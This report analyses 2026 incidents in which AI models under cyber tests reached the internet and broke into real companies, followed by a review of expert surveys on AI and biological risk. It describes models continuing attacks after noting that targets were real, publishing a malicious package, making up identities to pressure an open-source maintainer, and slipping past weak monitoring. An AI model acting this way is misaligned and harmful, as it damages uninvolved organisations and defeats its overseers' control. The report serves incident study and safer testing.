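Between April and July 2026, AI models taking hacking tests broke into the computers of several real companies. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation. Most of these tests came from Irregular, an Israeli contractor that measures models' hacking ability for the companies that build them.

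### A security company founded by AI researchers

Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*, both have master's degrees in computer science and they met at debating championships. Lahav had worked in AI research at IBM, and Nevo in Google's research department. Some of the firm's 35 to 45 employees may have come from penetration testing, but its leaders came to security from AI, unlike Gryphon's virologists, who came to AI from their own specialty. Lahav also co-authored a 2024 RAND report on protecting AI models from theft.

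Irregular (2025) announced $80 million of investment and annual revenue in the millions. The revenue comes from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and, according to CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*, from governments. Irregular's work has informed the testing of models including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4. In *Securing the AI Frontier*, published by its investor Sequoia Capital, Lahav predicts that future threats will come from AI systems interacting with one another, a concern closer to AI safety than to traditional penetration testing.

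In a typical test, Irregular tells a model to carry out a cyberattack and do whatever is necessary to reach its goal. Some of the tasks are impossible, and the firm scores the techniques the model tries, as The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* explains. A developer's order usually requires thousands of simulations, with results due in two or three days.

### The rules a penetration tester works under

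Breaking into a computer without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, so penetration testers first get written authorisation from someone entitled to give it. In 2019, police in Iowa arrested two testers inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired their firm, but the county sheriff said the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

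The contract then sets the scope of the test, meaning which systems and actions it allows. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for security professionals, lists the usual terms. The two sides name the targets and the excluded systems, specify which login details the tester may use, and agree when she must stop. She must tell the client if she finds production data, meaning a business's live records. Rules of engagement may also cover whether she can deceive employees, and both sides normally have someone to call if the test must end immediately.

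These rules mainly protect the target's owner, who is usually also the client. When Irregular tests a model, the client is an AI developer, the model is the attacker, and the target is an imaginary company. That company has no owner to insist on a list of excluded systems, and the developer's own computers are not at risk.

### Four developers and one contractor

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the best-documented break-ins. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. It found six runs in which Claude had reached the internet through Irregular's test environment and entered the systems of a real organisation. Anthropic's prompt had told Claude that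 it was in a simulation with no internet access.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name instead. It took login details and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the fifth run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it before the registry removed it about an hour later. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company.

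The models' written reasoning shows that each of them came across evidence that its target was real. Opus 4.7 acknowledged this in all four runs but continued, twice reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet were real, then concluded that it wasn't, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Only the research model stopped. Anthropic suggests that newer models may behave better, but accepts that three incidents in different scenarios cannot establish this.

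Google's case became public last. In May, Gemini guessed a password at a company that shared its name with Irregular's fictional target, then found exposed login details online and used them to enter two other companies' systems. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports Google's statement that the model stopped once it realised the companies were real. Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July. Google informed the companies and the federal authorities, but told the public only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said no damage had occurred and compared the episode to a bug bounty. The comparison is poor because companies that offer bug bounties invite strangers to test them on published terms, which these three had not done.

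On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that in one of Irregular's tests its model had exploited a real website with the same name as the fictional target, then used credentials it found to operate the site. Meta confirmed a similar break-in the next day. Meta had learned of the case from Irregular and promised a full report once it had established the facts.

### Irregular's account beside its clients'

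Later in August, Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traced the incidents to one scenario, in which a model helps a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name and missed a little-known website that already used it. Models from several customers attacked the site. One business was therefore probably the victim of several developers' models, so the number of companies affected is likely to be smaller than the total of eight in the developers' disclosures. Irregular has not published its own total.

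Irregular's account differs from its clients' accounts in two places. Irregular says the issue came from a single scenario, while Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different one. Irregular may mean that the same open internet connection caused all three. But a shared cause does not make several break-ins one incident, as Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, pointed out in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

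Irregular also said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had made none, although Irregular had told Google about the Gemini break-ins weeks earlier. On 7 August, a reporter had asked Irregular whether other clients were affected, and it had declined to go into details, according to Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Penetration testers keep their clients' secrets, and the client normally decides whether to publish, but those secrets are normally about the client's own systems. Irregular applied the same discretion to break-ins at companies that had not hired a tester.

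Irregular's post says twice that the affected third parties had been told, though not by whom or when, so The Record was too harsh in writing that Irregular had not said whether they had been. Woodward's broader complaint is better supported, because Irregular gave no dates and no way for an outsider to check its corrections. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) reports that Lahav told Bloomberg in November that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that Irregular had fixed this the same day. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the error, since Anthropic's earliest incident was in April.

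### The same trouble at a government institute

Irregular's carelessness does not fully explain the problem, because the more careful cyber team at Britain's AISI ran into it too. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in late July, in which seven models attacked two simulated networks. AISI had given the models live internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that AISI had not authorized, some of which targeted real people.

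In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was avoided only because someone was vigilant.

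Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures may exaggerate the difference between the models, because agents that found what earlier agents had left behind were not starting afresh. AISI's overall rate of one run in 12 is far above Anthropic's six in 141,006, but Anthropic counted every cyber test in which Claude could have reached the internet, including many short and easy ones.

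AISI was more open than Irregular. It gave the number of runs, named the models and described its own mistakes, including prompts that wrongly implied the task could not be solved within the rules. It did not need a client's permission to publish, although it depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access to their models.

### Which rules failed

| Rule | Tests at Irregular | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
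| Authorisation | The companies entered had not agreed | The people targeted had not agreed |
| Scope | Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look | The prompt listed excluded systems, but not what agents could do online |
| A way to stop | No live monitoring caught the break-ins | An alert came after about three days, and all runs ended within an hour |
| Notice | Anthropic contacted the organisations three days after identifying the incidents; Gemini's break-ins in May came to light in late July | AISI told OpenAI six days after the alert, and GitHub before publishing |

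Scope is the hardest of these rules to transfer from human testers to models. A human tester who finds that her target is a real hospital has good reasons to stop, because she could go to prison and her firm could lose its business. She can also call the client to ask. A model under test faces no such penalties and may have nobody to ask. A written scope is reliable only if the model interprets it correctly, and how the model interprets instructions is one of the things the test is supposed to reveal.

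Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly listed what was in and out of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. AISI's runs give some reason to doubt that. According to OpenAI, AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. It did not forbid social engineering or explain how agents could use the internet, so the runs do not show that models ignore clear limits. But some agents strayed even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, and no one writing a contract can anticipate every route a capable attacker will find.

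Telling Claude that it had no internet access probably made matters worse, because a real company on its network then looked like part of the test. Developers had also run the tests without the filters that block hacking in their public products, because the filters would have hidden the models' abilities. That left isolation as the main barrier. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

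The runs should have been easier to stop. Irregular argues that monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity, and that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Spot checks would indeed not have been enough, since a reviewer who read 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 transcripts at random would have had about a 4 percent chance of seeing any of the six. But in a test that is supposed to have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a warning sign, whatever the model is doing with it. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day it looked for them. Monitoring is harder in tests like AISI's, where some outside connections are legitimate.

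Security professionals and AI safety researchers can read these logs differently. Experts who spoke to CNBC thought the coverage was overdramatic, since the models were told to find weaknesses and found one. Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. AISI said it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company, but not why it continued after writing that the company was real. Penetration testers can fix the connection, but their training is little help in explaining the model's behavior.

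### Who investigated the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated test by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, and attacked Hugging Face in July. No contractor's mistake contributed to the attack, and ComplexDiscovery confirms that Irregular had no part in it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible.

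On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own. METR studied the agents' reasoning and how they worked together. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the test was scored.

Hugging Face, which provided the evidence from the victim's side, recovered roughly 17,600 agent actions, according to SC Media. The actions involved four accounts on four outside services. OpenAI said in July that it was working with Hugging Face on the forensic investigation and had reported the flaw privately to the software's maker, as coordinated disclosure requires. Incident-response companies specialise in finding out what an intruder took and whether it left a way back in, but no outside company of this kind appears to have published an investigation.

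METR was a sensible choice for working out why the agents acted as they did, since few incident responders have experience of reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic and AISI have also asked METR for independent reviews. But METR needs the developers' cooperation to see transcripts and test models, and a breached company may care less about an agent's motives than about its customers' data. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed the break-ins, so much of the evidence may be in Anthropic's logs.

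Security professionals otherwise contributed mostly as critics. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this kind of monitoring was essentially Irregular's job. Katie Moussouris, whose company Luta Security helps others look for software flaws, compared AI testing to Marie Curie handling radium with her bare hands. She applied the comparison to the AI makers too, since they admit they do not fully know what their newest models can do.

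### How testing has changed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports that when Anthropic resumed external tests, it said it had relied too heavily on the test environment as a single layer of containment and now needed several independent controls. Reactor engineers call the use of several independent controls defence in depth.

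AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its work at the end of September. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made with support from the NCSC: tighter control of internet access, monitoring during each run, and a review of how it designs tests. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, had warned that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough.

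OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on scope, stop conditions and notification with outside testers, terms that a penetration-testing contract ordinarily covers. Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual review of what models do, and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to recheck fictional names before each run and to publish a white paper on safe testing.

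The Australian Signals Directorate, a security agency, adapted the old norms most directly. In November, its *Securing AI testing environments* advised testers to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, give it credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warned them not to rely solely on prompts or a model's own safeguards. Testers who follow this advice treat the model more as an intruder who already has access than as a colleague who has agreed to the rules of engagement.

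SC Media's commentary also proposes that contracts require an evaluator to record each test's configuration, so that if it discovers a fault months later, it can tell every client whose runs were affected. Clients would learn of a fault sooner, but the term would not help the companies that a model had entered, because they are not parties to the contract. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that British ministers intend to cover some of that gap by amending a cybersecurity bill to include the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses. They have not yet settled the details, including whether the bill would apply to an American developer whose model broke into a company during a test by an Israeli contractor.

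## What surveys show specialists believe about AI risk

Surveys of specialists are the most direct test of Haas's criterion of shared causal beliefs. A testing contract sets out which systems a specialist may attack, but it need not include her view on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The most detailed surveys concern biology, and they deal with misuse and accidents more than with loss of control.

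### The 2025 survey of biologists and biosecurity experts

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters how language models might affect the risk of an epidemic. FRI recruited the experts from the faculty of top molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, biosecurity think tanks and attendees of major workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these experts, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory work, 11 in biosecurity alone and eight in laboratory work alone.

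In FRI's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, participants estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again under 13 different assumptions about what language models could do. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3 percent to 1.5 percent on the assumption that a model could match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. The generalists' answers were similar.

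The experts thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. If AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a living influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if leading models also had to remain proprietary and be protected against jailbreaks, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These conditions are demanding, since a single developer could break the first by releasing a comparable model for anyone to download.

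The rise from 0.3 to 1.5 percent compares the medians of two sets of answers, and the expert in the middle of one set may not be in the middle of the other. It therefore doesn't mean that the typical expert thought a model's success on the test would make an epidemic five times as likely. The figures also don't isolate the effect of good virology advice. An expert told to assume that a model has matched the top virologists within a year or so may conclude that AI in general is improving faster than she expected, and raise her estimate for that reason.

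The bars on FRI's chart are confidence intervals for the median, so they show how precisely FRI estimated it, not how far apart the experts were. Parry and colleagues, also at FRI, give a better idea of the spread from a later survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters. The median estimate for a similar outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3 percent, but a quarter of the respondents gave 0.005 percent or less and another quarter gave 1 percent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

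Respondents whose answers varied this widely could still have agreed about how an epidemic might start and disagreed only about how many people would try to start one. Righetti (2025) separates these questions in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimating how many people have relevant training, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, and how often an attempt would lead to an epidemic. He then considers AI that enables another 10 percent of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that also helps with planning. He estimates that this would raise the annual risk of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent.

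Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed Righetti's work and gave median estimates of 0.1 percent without the AI help and 0.6 percent with it. They were very unsure of these figures, with a typical 90 percent range of 0.01 to 1 percent without the help and 0.1 to 3.3 percent with it.

Splitting the question this way matters because two experts can give the same estimate for different reasons. One may think almost nobody wants to cause a pandemic, while the other thinks more people want to but can't do the laboratory work. A model that gives good laboratory advice should worry the second expert much more than the first.

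### Two predictions that researchers could check

Nobody can check an estimate of 0.3 percent against a single year. A 2028 without an epidemic would fit an estimate of 1.5 percent almost as well, and only about 250 years without an epidemic would favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. But experts also made predictions about models and novices that researchers could check within months.

Most participants in the 2025 study did not expect a model to match the top virology team until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio made the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the team by April 2025. FRI thought models had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

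The experts in the later survey made the opposite mistake about Active Site's laboratory trial. Active Site had asked FRI in August 2025 for forecasts of how many novices would complete all three core tasks with and without AI models. The table gives the median forecasts and the rates the trial's designers had assumed.

| | Internet only | AI models and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
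| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's designers | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for the internet-only group may not have been far wrong. If the true success rate had been 12 percent, a group of 76 would have had five or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time. Chance can't plausibly explain the error in the other forecast, since a true rate of 27 percent would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people.

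Virologists made the least accurate forecasts of how many novices would succeed, perhaps because people forget how hard a technique was to learn once it has become routine. That would fit the sceptics' view that experts are often unaware of their own tacit knowledge. But judging by their medians, virologists also expected the smallest proportional benefit from models, a ratio of 1.3, which is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues estimated for the core tasks after pooling results from the whole trial. With only 17 virologists, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

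The experts therefore underestimated how quickly models' test scores would rise and overestimated how much models would help beginners with lab work. Because they erred in both directions, it is hard to dismiss them as either alarmist or complacent. The errors also suggest that the experts expected test scores and practical help to be more closely linked than they were. This inference is tentative because FRI asked different samples the two questions at different times, and some people in the second survey may already have known how well o3 had done.

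The two errors don't cancel out to give a reliable estimate of epidemic risk, which also depends on how many people would try to cause an epidemic and whether anyone would stop them.

Three months after the first survey, Parry and colleagues told 65 of the 77 respondents the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Respondents also estimated the risk if a new trial found success rates of 25 percent with models and 5 percent without, and the median was 0.7 percent. They saw the trial as relevant to the risk, but expected a fivefold gain in laboratory skill to raise it by much less than fivefold.

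The estimates in the second survey were much closer together. Respondents had by then seen the result and one another's forecasts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had forecast independently. They also expected little progress. If Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, the median respondent expected 7 percent of the group with models to succeed, rising to 11 percent by 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues later found that 2026 models avoid several of the mistakes that had misled participants, which makes those forecasts look low.

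The two surveys are also hard to reconcile. By August 2025, a model had matched virologists on a test, which respondents to the earlier survey had said would raise the risk to 1.5 percent, yet the median in the trial survey was still 0.3 percent. The later sample had a larger share of superforecasters, and some respondents may have been counting on safeguards. Experts may also have found the result less alarming once it had happened and nothing terrible had followed. If so, they are poor at predicting how their own risk estimates will change when a given condition is met.

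### What nuclear, biology and AI experts thought in 2022

FRI had compared several fields in 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters who took part made forecasts about AI, nuclear weapons and disease, and tried to change one another's minds. According to FRI's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks*, the median expert saw a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, and a 6 percent chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster put these chances at 9 and 1 percent.

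Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that every group thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear war to cause either disaster. The order of the three risks was the same whether the estimates came from experts rating their own field, experts rating other fields, or generalists who study existential risk. These categories combine people from different professions, so they don't show what the biologists alone thought of AI. Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war.

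People who gave a high estimate for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. A nuclear specialist's estimate of AI risk may therefore reflect her general outlook as much as the risk itself. For example, someone who thinks institutions usually fail in a crisis has a reason to worry about all three dangers.

Two of the biologists' forecasts seem inconsistent. Their median forecast for the number of biological attacks with more than 100,000 deaths by 2050 was zero, but they gave engineered pathogens a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 0.8 percent. The different dates may partly explain this. Williams suggests that the experts may not have connected their answers, or may have been thinking of a route that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on purpose. If they were thinking of AI systems doing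 this, some biosecurity experts shared a central belief of the AI safety network in 2022, but we can't tell from the tournament's questions whether they were.

By 2025, FRI could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts answering questions in their own fields were about as accurate as superforecasters. Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI met the standard that month. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended existing trends. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no relationship with their estimates of long-term danger, so readers can't use the scores to decide whether to believe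 the worried experts or the calm ones.

The way FRI worded its questions may also have mattered. In a survey of the public, it found that people's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds (such as "1 in 10,000") than in percentages. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity under the announcement, thought the effect was probably smaller for people who had considered the subject before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could far exceed the fivefold difference between 0.3 and 1.5 percent.

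The tournament is a poor guide to what nuclear specialists believe now, because they answered before most of them could have used a capable chatbot. Cyberattacks were not among its main subjects, and FRI's 2025 study recruited biologists and biosecurity experts. Public statements by nuclear and cybersecurity specialists can't replace a survey, because people with strong opinions are more likely to publish them and thousands of their colleagues have said nothing. Among those who have spoken, Khlaaf doubts many of the claims made in AI safety, Schneier doubts Anthropic's claims, and Haigh of the NCSC takes AI's advance in hacking seriously.

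### Anonymous interviews and expert meetings

Interviews can show the reasons behind experts' probability estimates. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, spoke to more than a dozen biosecurity experts from governments, foundations, universities and companies. It offered them anonymity because disagreements in the field can become heated. Its *Anonymous answers* includes 12 experts' views on AI. The interviews took place about a year before publication, when models were much weaker, so they are better evidence of how the experts reasoned than of what they think today.

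One expert found ChatGPT "completely uninteresting" as a threat and called warnings about language models science fiction. The same expert worried about AI tools that design biological molecules, because companies that make DNA to order mostly check whether a sequence resembles a known pathogen, and a newly designed sequence might not. Another had heard for 20 years that some new technology was about to turn everyone into a potential bioterrorist. A third thought that most would-be attackers don't know what questions to ask, and that models would soon remove this barrier, which few people mention.

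Some, but not all, of the experts had changed their work because of AI. One knew several people who had left biosecurity entirely for AI within a year, and feared that a lasting loss of so many capable people would be a mistake. Those people may well have joined the AI safety network. It is less clear whether the experts who stayed in biosecurity and added AI to their concerns belong to it.

The experts agreed more about what to do. At least four wanted controls at the point where a digital design becomes physical DNA, but for different reasons. One thought such controls would be easier to enforce than rules on AI models. The expert who dismissed ChatGPT assumed that powerful design tools would soon be freely available, leaving DNA suppliers as the only real checkpoint. As with the ABM Treaty, people with different beliefs can support the policy. Screening DNA orders was also a biosecurity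 policy before chatbots existed, so an expert can support it without accepting AI safety researchers' claims.

Participants in later expert meetings reached similar agreement on remedies. In June 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought more than 50 people, including congressional staff, to a roundtable in Washington. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), describes broad agreement that AI was changing biological risk. Several participants stressed that chatbots might enable more people to misuse biology, while others were more concerned about experts using specialised tools. Some cautioned that tacit knowledge and unpredictable experiments made it hard to say how much AI would help anyone. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022.

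RAND and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, held a workshop in Paris in February 2025 for policymakers, AI developers and biosecurity experts. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favoured acting on specific, measurable warning signs even when nobody could calculate the full risk. Similar reasoning underlies AI companies' capability thresholds. Khlaaf and Myers West, by contrast, demand that somebody first decide how much harm is tolerable.

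NTI held two online working groups in autumn 2024 with more than 50 experts from AI companies, universities and biosecurity organisations. The experts wanted standard third-party tests and better screening of the output of biological design tools. Teran, writing for NTI, quotes a participant who thought the risks from AI would become much greater as related technologies such as laboratory automation developed. On that view, AI is one of several causes of risk, and a biosecurity specialist could reasonably work on the others.

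A meeting report is weaker evidence of belief than a survey. When its writers say that "several" people thought something, readers can't tell whether the rest disagreed or were out of the room. A specialist may also keep her doubts to herself in front of her host or a possible funder.

### Who gets invited, and by whom

Differences in willingness to take part can change a survey's result. Suppose that 30 percent of virologists think AI poses a serious biological danger, and that they are three times as likely as their colleagues to answer a survey about it. They will then make up 56 percent of respondents (0.9 / 1.6), and a minority view in the profession will look like a majority view. This can happen without anyone intending it, because people who think a question is silly are less likely to answer it.

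In the 2022 tournament, FRI recruited some of its experts through organisations that work on existential risk. According to a passage from the full report, quoted in a reader's comment under FRI's announcement, about 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Williams counts 14 people in the biology group, eight of them graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. She warns that the group was not a representative sample of biosecurity experts.

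We can therefore infer little about biologists in general from their median estimate of a 1 percent chance that an engineered pathogen would cause human extinction. Participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk gave a similar estimate of 2 percent, but people who attend such a conference already think the subject is important. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, which uses the 2008 figure, warns that the organisers did not account for this kind of bias. Experts from older security fields can give high estimates too. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, as Righetti recounts, they put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent.

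In 2025, FRI surveyed a wider group that included faculty of leading laboratories as well as people who attend AI workshops. Comparing the two groups would help show whether involvement with AI safety is associated with greater worry. If the laboratory scientists gave similar answers, the median would look much more like an independent judgement by biologists. If the workshop attendees were more worried, the comparison would not show whether the workshops caused the worry or attracted people who were already worried.

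The host of a meeting has even more influence, because it chooses the guests and often frames the discussion. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation best known for its 2023 call to pause the training of powerful models, partnered on and funded the Washington roundtable. One of its staff wrote one of the three background papers, and staff of the Federation of American Scientists wrote the other two. Haas counts drafting such papers as a sign of membership. The institute helped set the terms of the discussion, but the biologists who came to listen had not necessarily accepted them.

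Another of Haas's signs is that the same names recur, and in this small field the same few dozen people keep consulting one another. Ella Guest worked on RAND's 2023 planning study and on the report of the Paris workshop. Bridget Williams of FRI wrote up the tournament's biological results, helped run Righetti's survey and co-wrote the account of the trial forecasts. Righetti, who was also a senior author of the trial, thanks dozens of people for discussions or interviews, among them Guest, Casagrande and SecureBio's co-founder Kevin Esvelt. But he also thanks Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Brent, who disagree sharply with each other about tacit knowledge.

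Survey researchers can also influence how specialists express their views. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately and then discuss them together. Because specialists may have little practice with probabilities, they receive advice on forecasting and do exercises to check whether they are overconfident, and superforecasters question their reasoning. The virologists' forecasts of the laboratory trial show why this help is useful. But in this study the forecasters teach their epistemic norms to the specialists. A biologist who thinks that nobody can put a meaningful number on the risk can record that opinion only by leaving the box empty.

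Surveying a random sample of a professional society's members, and publishing the response rate, would better show what virologists, penetration testers or reactor engineers believe. The survey should allow "nobody can know" as an answer and ask separately about loss of control over AI.
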